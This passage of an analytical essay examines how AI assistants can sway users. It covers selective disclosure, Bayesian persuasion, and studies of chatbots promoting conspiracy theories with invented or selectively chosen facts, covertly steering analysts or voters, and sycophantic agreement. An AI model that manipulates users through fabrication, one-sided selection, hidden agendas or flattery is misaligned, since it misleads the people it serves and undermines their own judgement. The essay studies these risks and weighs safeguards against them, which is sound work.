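Implicature may explain part of the difference, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But framing can work without a false belief, because someone can know that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead and still feel differently about the two descriptions. Both are true, so a rule against false statements gives no reason to prefer either one. A rule could require both, so that a surgeon who gives the survival rate also gives the death rate, but this works only where someone has worked out the alternative description in advance.

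### Ten reports, four of them shown

Selection is easier to treat mathematically. Suppose the rental customer wants to know whether a car is comfortable enough for a 900-kilometre drive, and starts out thinking this as likely as not. The assistant has found ten independent reports from earlier drivers, five favourable and five unfavourable. All are equally reliable. A favourable report is twice as likely if the car is comfortable as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2), and an unfavourable report is twice as likely if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, each favourable report doubles the odds that the car is comfortable and each unfavourable one halves them. After f favourable and u unfavourable reports,

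odds = 1 × 2^(f − u).

With all ten reports, the odds are 2⁰ = 1, so the customer's probability stays at 50%. Suppose the assistant shows her four favourable reports and leaves out the other six. If she takes the four as representative, her odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (94%). If she assumes the six missing reports are all unfavourable, her odds are 2^(4 − 6) = 1 to 4, or 20%. Both answers are based on the same four true reports, and neither matches the 50% that all ten reports support.

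By choosing which reports to show, the assistant can lead a trusting customer to a wide range of beliefs. Showing her only the five favourable reports would bring her belief to 97%, and showing her only the five unfavourable ones would bring it to 3%. A truth rule would allow any of these messages because every report is genuine.

A well-informed customer could do better than either extreme. Suppose she knows that the assistant has room for only four reports and fills it with favourable ones whenever it can. From four favourable reports, she can then infer only that at least four of the ten were favourable. The likelihood ratios imply that each report is favourable with probability 2/3 if the car is comfortable and 1/3 if it isn't, so the chance of at least four is about 98% for a comfortable car and 44% for an uncomfortable one. Her odds should rise to 0.98/0.44, or about 2.2 to 1, which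 is 69%. She is still above 50% because she can't tell that this car has so many unfavourable reports. Over many cars, 69% would be the right level of confidence after such a message. But she can reason this way only if she knows how many reports there were and how the assistant chose among them.

### When silence counts against the speaker

Economists have asked when a listener's suspicion alone is enough to stop selective disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave an answer in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes an equilibrium in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

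Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5, so sellers with quality 6 or more would do better by proving it. Only qualities 1 to 5 are then silent and buyers pay 3 for a silent product, so sellers with a 4 or 5 disclose too. The remaining silent products are worth 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 disclose, and then sellers with a 2. In the end only sellers with the worst product stay silent, and buyers can infer its quality from their silence.

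The same reasoning corrects the sceptical customer's mistake. She puts the car at 20% because the assistant held back a fifth favourable report, which she counts as unfavourable. An assistant that wanted to sell the car would show her that report too. Her odds would then be 2^(5 − 5) = 1, a probability of 50%, which is what all ten reports support. The five reports still missing are unfavourable, so she would now be right to count them that way.

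This result depends on several conditions. The speaker must be unable to lie or stand to lose by lying, and must be able to prove true claims easily. The speaker must also gain from making a better impression. A seller has no reason to disclose anything if the buyer can use it to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves the seller no profit. Finally, the listener must know which way the speaker wants to sway her, because otherwise she can't tell what kind of news is missing.

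She must also know that the speaker has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that when she doesn't, the step-by-step pressure to disclose no longer operates. A seller with bad news can then hide among sellers who have no news. This seems to be the normal situation with a chat assistant. The rental customer doesn't know whether the assistant found ten reports or four. If it found only four, 94% would be the correct conclusion, and treating the gaps as bad news would be a mistake.

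Finally, listeners have to infer that withheld news is bad, and many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected it to work. Someone who asks an assistant about one trip gets little of that feedback.

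Not all selection is harmful, since no useful answer includes everything. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and political campaigns that use personal data to choose which information to show each person, and find that receivers as well as senders can benefit. The outcome depends on how much the senders compete, whether receivers are wary of the data collection, and whether firms can also personalise prices. For example, a customer with a bad back may be glad to see the reports about seats first. But the same data would let an assistant work out which four reports were most likely to make her book.

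### A prosecutor and a rational judge

A speaker who decides what to investigate can influence even a perfectly rational listener who sees every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially put the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3. The judge wants a correct verdict, so she convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome truthfully. The judge also knows how he designed the investigation.

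If he investigated nothing, she would always acquit. If he settled the question completely, she would convict 30% of the time. His best choice lies in between. He designs an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt 3 times in 7 when the defendant is innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge's probability is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

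which is just enough to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does as the prosecutor wishes when she is exactly undecided. Slightly stronger evidence would remove the tie.) Such a result comes up with probability 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, of whom 70 are innocent, she therefore convicts 60, and half of those are innocent.

The prosecutor gains because he loses nothing when a result makes the judge certain of innocence, since she would have acquitted anyway. Making her certain in those cases lets him bring her just to the threshold for conviction in all the others. If he allowed any more results that wrongly pointed to guilt, such results would no longer persuade her to convict.

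The prosecutor's evidence doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about all 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions, which is again 70. A full investigation would have made her right every time. Her average belief that a defendant is guilty also stays at 0.3, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. An auditor who measured only average beliefs would find no influence, although the conviction rate has risen from zero to 60%.

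A rental assistant could do the same by choosing which price comparison to run. Suppose it picked one that always favoured the firm's car when that car was the best deal, and favoured it 3 times in 7 when it wasn't. The assistant could then report every result in full and still win bookings from customers who would have got a better deal elsewhere. Real customers would be easier to influence than the judge, because they don't know how the assistant chose the comparison.

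### AI summaries of two historical events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's factually accurate writing shifts opinions in practice, including when nobody asks it to persuade. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal, or as a conservative. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

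The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default GPT-4o summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The default summaries' effect of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single step on the scale. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias* calls the effects "modest" and warns that they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, a possibility the experiment did not test.

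The evidence is stronger for the intended framings than for the default one. The liberal summaries had similar effects on liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. That is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample, so the default result needs replication, preferably with more events and a newer model.

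The experiment uses Wikipedia as its reference, and Wikipedia has its own slant in what it includes. The experiment therefore measures how much two accurate accounts differ in their effects, but doesn't establish which is fairer. It also doesn't separate the effect of choosing facts from the effect of choosing words. It does show that an instruction about viewpoint can move opinions while the facts remain accurate.

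### Telling a model to be accurate

A truth rule is more effective when the conclusion itself is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated it again. Most sent four or five messages.

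In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. The third experiment also used standard GPT-4o, but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. An automated system built on a web-searching model scored the accuracy of the factual claims. The table shows Costello and colleagues' results for conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory.

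| Model | Invention allowed? | Model tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | Yes | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard | No, accurate claims only | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
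| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to invent claims, it was about as good at promoting theories as at arguing against them. Its arguments against them lowered belief by 12 or 13 points. People also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. The accuracy instruction cut the promotional effect by more than 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly less than before. This general instruction gave true conclusions an advantage even though the researchers never told the model which theories were false. That is strong evidence that a truth rule has a real effect.

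The ten-reports example suggests why. A speaker who may invent reports can keep adding favourable ones until the listener is convinced. A rule against invention still lets the speaker choose which real reports to present, but those run out, and there are usually fewer strong ones for a false theory.

The instruction also made the model change sides. In about 15% of the conversations, it didn't argue for the theory as ordered. When the researchers read 60 such conversations, they found that the model had often begun to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to this change of sides, but their averages point to a more even split. If x is the average change in the other 85% of conversations, then

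0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55,

so x is about 7.8. A fall from 11.9 to 7.8 would account for a little over half of the total reduction, and the rest would come from the conversations in which the model turned against the theory. This is only a rough calculation, because the model may have turned against the least plausible theories and kept arguing for the easier ones.

Because of this split, a filter that deleted false claims might achieve only part of the reduction that the instruction did. It could weaken the arguments, but it probably wouldn't make the model start arguing for the other side.

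The design of the third experiment also makes the size of the benefit uncertain. The researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and added the demand for accuracy at the same time, so the results don't show how much the demand would achieve in an ordinary chat, where nobody has given such permission. The participants were recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment, although age did not reliably predict how much people's views changed. The researchers did not register this experiment separately in advance, and they label its results exploratory.

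GPT-5.2's behavior strengthens the main conclusion. Although it was allowed to invent evidence, few of its claims were false, and in 62.5% of conversations it argued against the theory it was told to promote. The other three companies' models could presumably behave this way too, but their safeguards did not make them do so at the time of the study.

### What persuasion remained

Under the accuracy instruction, promotion still raised belief by 4.6 points overall, and by about 7.8 points where the model followed its instructions. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model paltered by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and no experiment tested it directly.

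In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points, slightly more than the experiment's average. Claude Opus 4.6 also raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did, though its share of false claims was less than half as large. The models differ in many other ways, but false claims were clearly not the only thing that persuaded people.

Other explanations are possible. With 5.9% of claims false and about 12 checkable claims per conversation, participants still read an average of about 0.7 false claims, and one may be enough if it is the most striking. The scoring system counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100, so half-supported claims were not counted. About 9% of the theories were not clearly false, and some increase in belief in those may have been reasonable. The most accurate conversations may also have been about the theories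 with the most real evidence behind them. The model's confident tone or dense factual argument could have persuaded people even without careful selection of facts.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using a fixed set of verified facts about each theory. One group would see only the facts that support the theory, and another would see all of them. If belief rose only in the first group, the omissions would be responsible. The test would also show whether a correction can undo this kind of influence. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, but a correction would have less to rebut if every claim were true.

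Selection is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the remaining effect, but this has not been established. The harm may also be more limited than the change in belief suggests. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted social media posts before and after the chat. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people who would post in favour of them by 23.9 percentage points, but no model that promoted a theory increased that share by a statistically significant amount.

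A firm could extend its truth rule to cover omissions, as the law does when it treats some half-truths as misrepresentations. The rental site could require any summary of drivers' reports to state how many the assistant found and how many were favourable. A program with access to the search results can check this. "Five of ten drivers found it comfortable" leaves the customer's estimate at the correct 50%. The rule works because someone has already decided which ten reports count. It would not stop the assistant from choosing a search that tended to return favourable reports, as the prosecutor chose his tests, and then counting the results exactly.

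## Persuasion by argument and evidence

A firm can require its assistant to report every driver's verdict and still leave it free to argue. Suppose the rental customer says that flying is quicker. The assistant replies with the hours she would spend getting to and through two airports. When she says the drive sounds tiring, it lists good places to stop, and when she mentions the cost of fuel, it gives today's price. All of this could be true and relevant, and none of it is hidden. A human salesperson would eventually run out of facts or patience, but a language model writes hundreds of words in seconds, finds something to say to almost any objection, and then does the same for the next customer.

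### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, measured how far such conversations change political opinions. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

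Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models were less persuasive than with the basic instruction when they used either of two techniques from campaign psychology: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's own experiences, as a canvasser might. The table shows how much several changes increased persuasion.

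| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Using information about the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers trained the reward model, a second model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Every draft could be a permitted message, so a filter would not block the one that was sent.

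Personalisation mattered least, although much of the public worry had been about it. The number of claims seems to matter more. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. That figure comes from comparing strategies that also differ in other ways, and the correlation behind it is uncertain (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99).

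The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People responded to what looked like evidence, some of which was false, so the result doesn't mean that they respond to good evidence.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also shift people's views about candidates, which are often firmer than their views about policies. Before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes of conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the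 following year, the shift among opposing voters reached about 10 points.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports figures that David Rand, a senior author of the research, gave AFP. Roughly one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote after talking to a chatbot, as did about one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the US effect remained after a month. Rand added that stated intentions aren't votes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the effect didn't depend on the chatbot passing for a person.

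PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand thinks the models were reproducing a pattern in their training data.

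### Newer models against campaign adverts

Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so these effects need to be compared with those of human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with 5,198 people, which found no detectable difference between chatbot and human persuasion on immigration. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants.

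Their first experiment, in August 2025, included a 30-to-60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The 5.9 figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault showed the new participants a blank page.

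The chatbots typed a median of 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute, so length probably explains some of their lead. The percentages also look larger than results on a 0-to-100 scale because they count everyone who moved into support, even if their opinion changed only slightly.

Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told the model to supply information. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so, reducing its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

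### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had a record of changing minds. Both argued by text for positions on UK policy, and listeners rated their agreement with those positions from 0 to 100. All the human persuaders except the first group in the table competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Effects are in points, relative to people who chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

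| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They began making more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

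The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The cap reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. This is the best evidence that the AI's lead came from volume, because it should have kept some advantage if its individual arguments had been much better than the debaters'. The cap changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

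In a fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser, or to a model on an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were small, and the canvassers worked by text, without any advantage they would get from voice and face. The result still matters because a change in opinion doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at producing political action.

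Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 listeners from the three opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading limits the damage to someone's settled opinions, but it does not undo actions already taken, such as a customer giving up her plane ticket.

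### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these experiments put people into a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

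Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. The 21-point effect is close to the 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues found on immigration, so the weak covert effect can't be explained by participants being unusually hard to persuade.

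Lack of exposure might explain why the average shift was only 0.034. If only one participant in ten ever raised the policy and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, that average would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. Alternatively, most participants may have met a few passing arguments that hardly affected them. The everyday effect on this kind of opinion is small under either explanation, but the first would leave a large risk for anyone who discusses the subject at length. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

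Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no real-world sign of the large effects that studies report. One firm that runs AI texting for Democratic campaigns told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that more than 3 million messages had led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 85 messages. Ordinary chatbots also seem to recommend candidates only rarely. In an audit described in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), people used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT whom they should have supported given a particular priority. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616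 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election.

This evidence is reassuring about politics, but it covers personal decisions poorly. The rental customer starts the conversation herself, on the subject where the firm wants to influence her, and she may have no settled view. The same is true of someone who asks whether to leave a job or take a medicine. People may also fail to notice the influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book under one of five conditions. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored titles, only 17.9% of readers detected the bias, compared with 9.5% when the chatbot also concealed its intent.

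Eight weeks may also be too short for someone to start depending on a chatbot's judgement. As with the five uninformed rental customers, a small average can hide large shifts among vulnerable people, such as those who are grieving or ill.

### When good reasons become undue influence

El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion never involves process harm, however well it works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. There are good reasons for this view. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something relevant has used her own judgement. A speaker who withheld the reasons for fear that they would persuade her would be deciding for her what she may know. A speaker who knows far more than the listener doesn't wrong her by that alone, since patients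 consult doctors because doctors know more.

Some experiments support this view. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), dialogues that presented facts changed people's conspiracy beliefs about as much when the AI had no aim to persuade, and persuasion without facts was much less effective. Telling people about the aim didn't detectably weaken the effect. If the facts account for most of the effect and people know the speaker's aim, the speaker doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

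Listeners who are free to inspect a reason may still be unable to. The AI in the expert comparison made about 37 checkable claims in roughly 15 minutes of conversation. If checking each one took two minutes, a careful listener would need about 74 more minutes. The listeners in that study mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones by instinct. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Even when every claim is sound, a listener isn't changing her mind because of that if false claims would have moved her just as far.

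Textbooks don't manipulate their readers, even though nobody checks every sentence in one. Their influence is acceptable mainly because their authors and editors tried to get things right and readers have grounds to think so, rather than because readers scrutinize the content. A defence of persuasive chatbots that cites textbooks therefore has to show that the chatbot also tries to get things right and that its users have grounds to think so. An instruction to win the argument doesn't show either.

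One-sided argument can also settle a question that the evidence leaves open. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") describes an Anthropic experiment on this. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss had determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts this. The agents had instructions to argue convincingly without distorting the data, and to give up their position if the evidence went against it.

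Without any influence, the analysts would have chosen the method picked by the coin flip about half the time, but they chose it 86% of the time. When an analyst already leaned the other way, the agent changed their mind in 60% of cases. Although 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% acknowledged it. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, so the effect in everyday work may well be smaller. But the analysts were experts working in their own field, and a coin flip still largely determined which methods they used, even though they may have heard only sound reasons.

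Unequal ability causes a subtler problem. People often test a claim by raising objections, which works because a speaker with a weak case usually runs out of answers. Suppose an ordinary salesperson has an accurate and convincing answer to an objection 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Each good answer then triples the odds that the claim is true (0.9/0.3 = 3). If the answers are independent, a customer who starts at even odds should reach 27 to 1, or about 96%, after three good answers.

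Now suppose a model can find such an answer 99% of the time for a true claim and 90% of the time for a false one. Each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so three of them justify

1.1³ / (1 + 1.1³) ≈ 57%.

A customer who judges the model as she would judge a salesperson ends up 96% confident in its conclusion, although it told her nothing false. The same three answers deserve less trust when the speaker could easily have produced similar ones for the opposite conclusion.

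The customer would be fine if she knew this and allowed for it. That suggests looking at what the listener can reasonably assume about the speaker. A barrister's closing speech is one-sided and highly skilled, but the court knows whose side she is on, and an equally trained opponent gets to reply. If a client's own lawyer argued the same way to talk him into a settlement that paid the lawyer better, most people would call it undue influence. A campaign's chatbot that says whom it works for resembles the barrister, except that no opponent replies. A general assistant is closer to the client's lawyer, because people ask it for advice.

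Strong argument by itself doesn't seem to be undue influence. It becomes undue when a listener relies on the speaker for advice and the speaker chooses reasons to win the case, as an advocate would. The honest adviser from the earlier limit on influence is a suitable comparison here too. Such an adviser needn't give each side equal time. For example, a doctor who explains that smoking causes cancer doesn't also have to make a case for tobacco.

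### What a limit on effective argument would block

The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive could also serve as a filter, blocking any reply predicted to change the user's beliefs by more than a set limit. This would catch arguments that a list of forbidden phrases misses, but it would also block good teaching. A student who is 90% sure that heavy objects fall faster than light ones should change his mind a lot after a clear explanation, and the filter would be more likely to block clearer explanations. A 60-year-old smoker who thinks it is too late to benefit from quitting would not be shown the most convincing evidence that it isn't.

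DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, would run into the same filter. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that its developers tested it on 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The chatbot answers each person's own reasons with evidence, which is also how a skilled promoter of such theories would work.

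A limit on belief change can favour messages that promote false beliefs over messages that correct them. In the accuracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o's rebuttals of conspiracy theories moved belief by 11.0 points and its promotion of them by 4.6. A filter that blocked messages with an average shift of more than 10 points would stop the rebuttals and allow the promotion.

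The engineer could exempt subjects with a settled answer, such as falling objects or smoking. That would allow much of teaching and health advice, but it requires a reliable source for the answer, and there isn't one for the minimum wage or for whether this customer would enjoy the drive. On such subjects, whoever sets the exemptions decides which arguments may succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that companies could give one side an advantage in public contests through the positions their models will and won't argue for.

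A cap on length and speed can be enforced without judging the arguments, by a filter that counts words and delays replies. In the expert comparison, the cap reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and so did their ratings of the arguments' strength. Under the same cap, a tutor or a medical assistant would be limited to about 50 words per reply, with a delay of a minute and a half before each one. A firm could reasonably reserve the cap for sales and campaign chats, where long, instant answers mostly benefit the seller.

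## Flattery and agreement

A cap on length does not stop a three-word reply from misleading someone. Suppose the rental customer, having read about the plane crashes, writes that driving is probably safer than flying, and the assistant answers "That makes sense." A rule against false statements would not catch this reply because it contains no fact to check, but the customer may become more confident in a false belief. Such replies reflect what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the merits.

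### Agreement counted as evidence

Another person's agreement is often evidence that a belief is correct. Suppose a friend who knows something about transport agrees with the customer 60% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she starts out 60% confident, her odds of being right are 1.5 to 1, and his agreement raises them to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

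An assistant that agrees with whatever she writes does so whether she is right or wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her belief should stay at 0.60. If she instead treats five such replies as five opinions like her friend's, her odds become

1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4,

which is a probability of about 0.92. She has made two mistakes. She assumed that the assistant would have disagreed if she were wrong, and she counted one source five times. Even her friend's fifth nod would be worth little, because his first one already told her what he thinks.

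The error can also reinforce itself. As she grows surer, she writes more firmly, and an assistant that matches her tone agrees more firmly. It might answer "It might be safer" with "That makes sense", but "I'm sure it's safer" with "You're absolutely right". If the likelihood ratio she assigns to each reply rises from 1.5 to 2.3 in steps of 0.2, her confidence reaches 0.97 after five rounds. Her remaining doubt is then about a third of what it would have been if the ratio had stayed at 1.5.

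An assistant can also agree without saying yes, by offering examples that fit what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who states a hypothesis drawn from her current beliefs and gets back an example generated as if that hypothesis were true. Write d₀ for what she knew before, d₁ for the new example and h for any hypothesis. If she takes the example for an independent sample of the world, then on average

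E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Across many users, the average belief is the same after the exchange as before it, so the group learns nothing. But individual users' beliefs change, and over many rounds they become certain. For example, if 100 users each start out giving the first of two rival hypotheses a probability of 0.60, about 60 end up convinced of the first and 40 of the second, whichever is true.

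Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers are even, so someone who guessed "increases by two" would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess was wrong, but would learn nothing from 8-10-12.

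| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The model had about the same effect without instructions as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, they told the model to praise participants but gave it no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples therefore probably mattered more than the compliments. The game is artificial, and 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The uninstructed model may also have been continuing an obvious pattern rather than showing a tendency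 to please, but participants would be misled either way.

### A perfect reasoner and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the whole loop with a user who makes no errors of inference. She wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. In the simulation it is true, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

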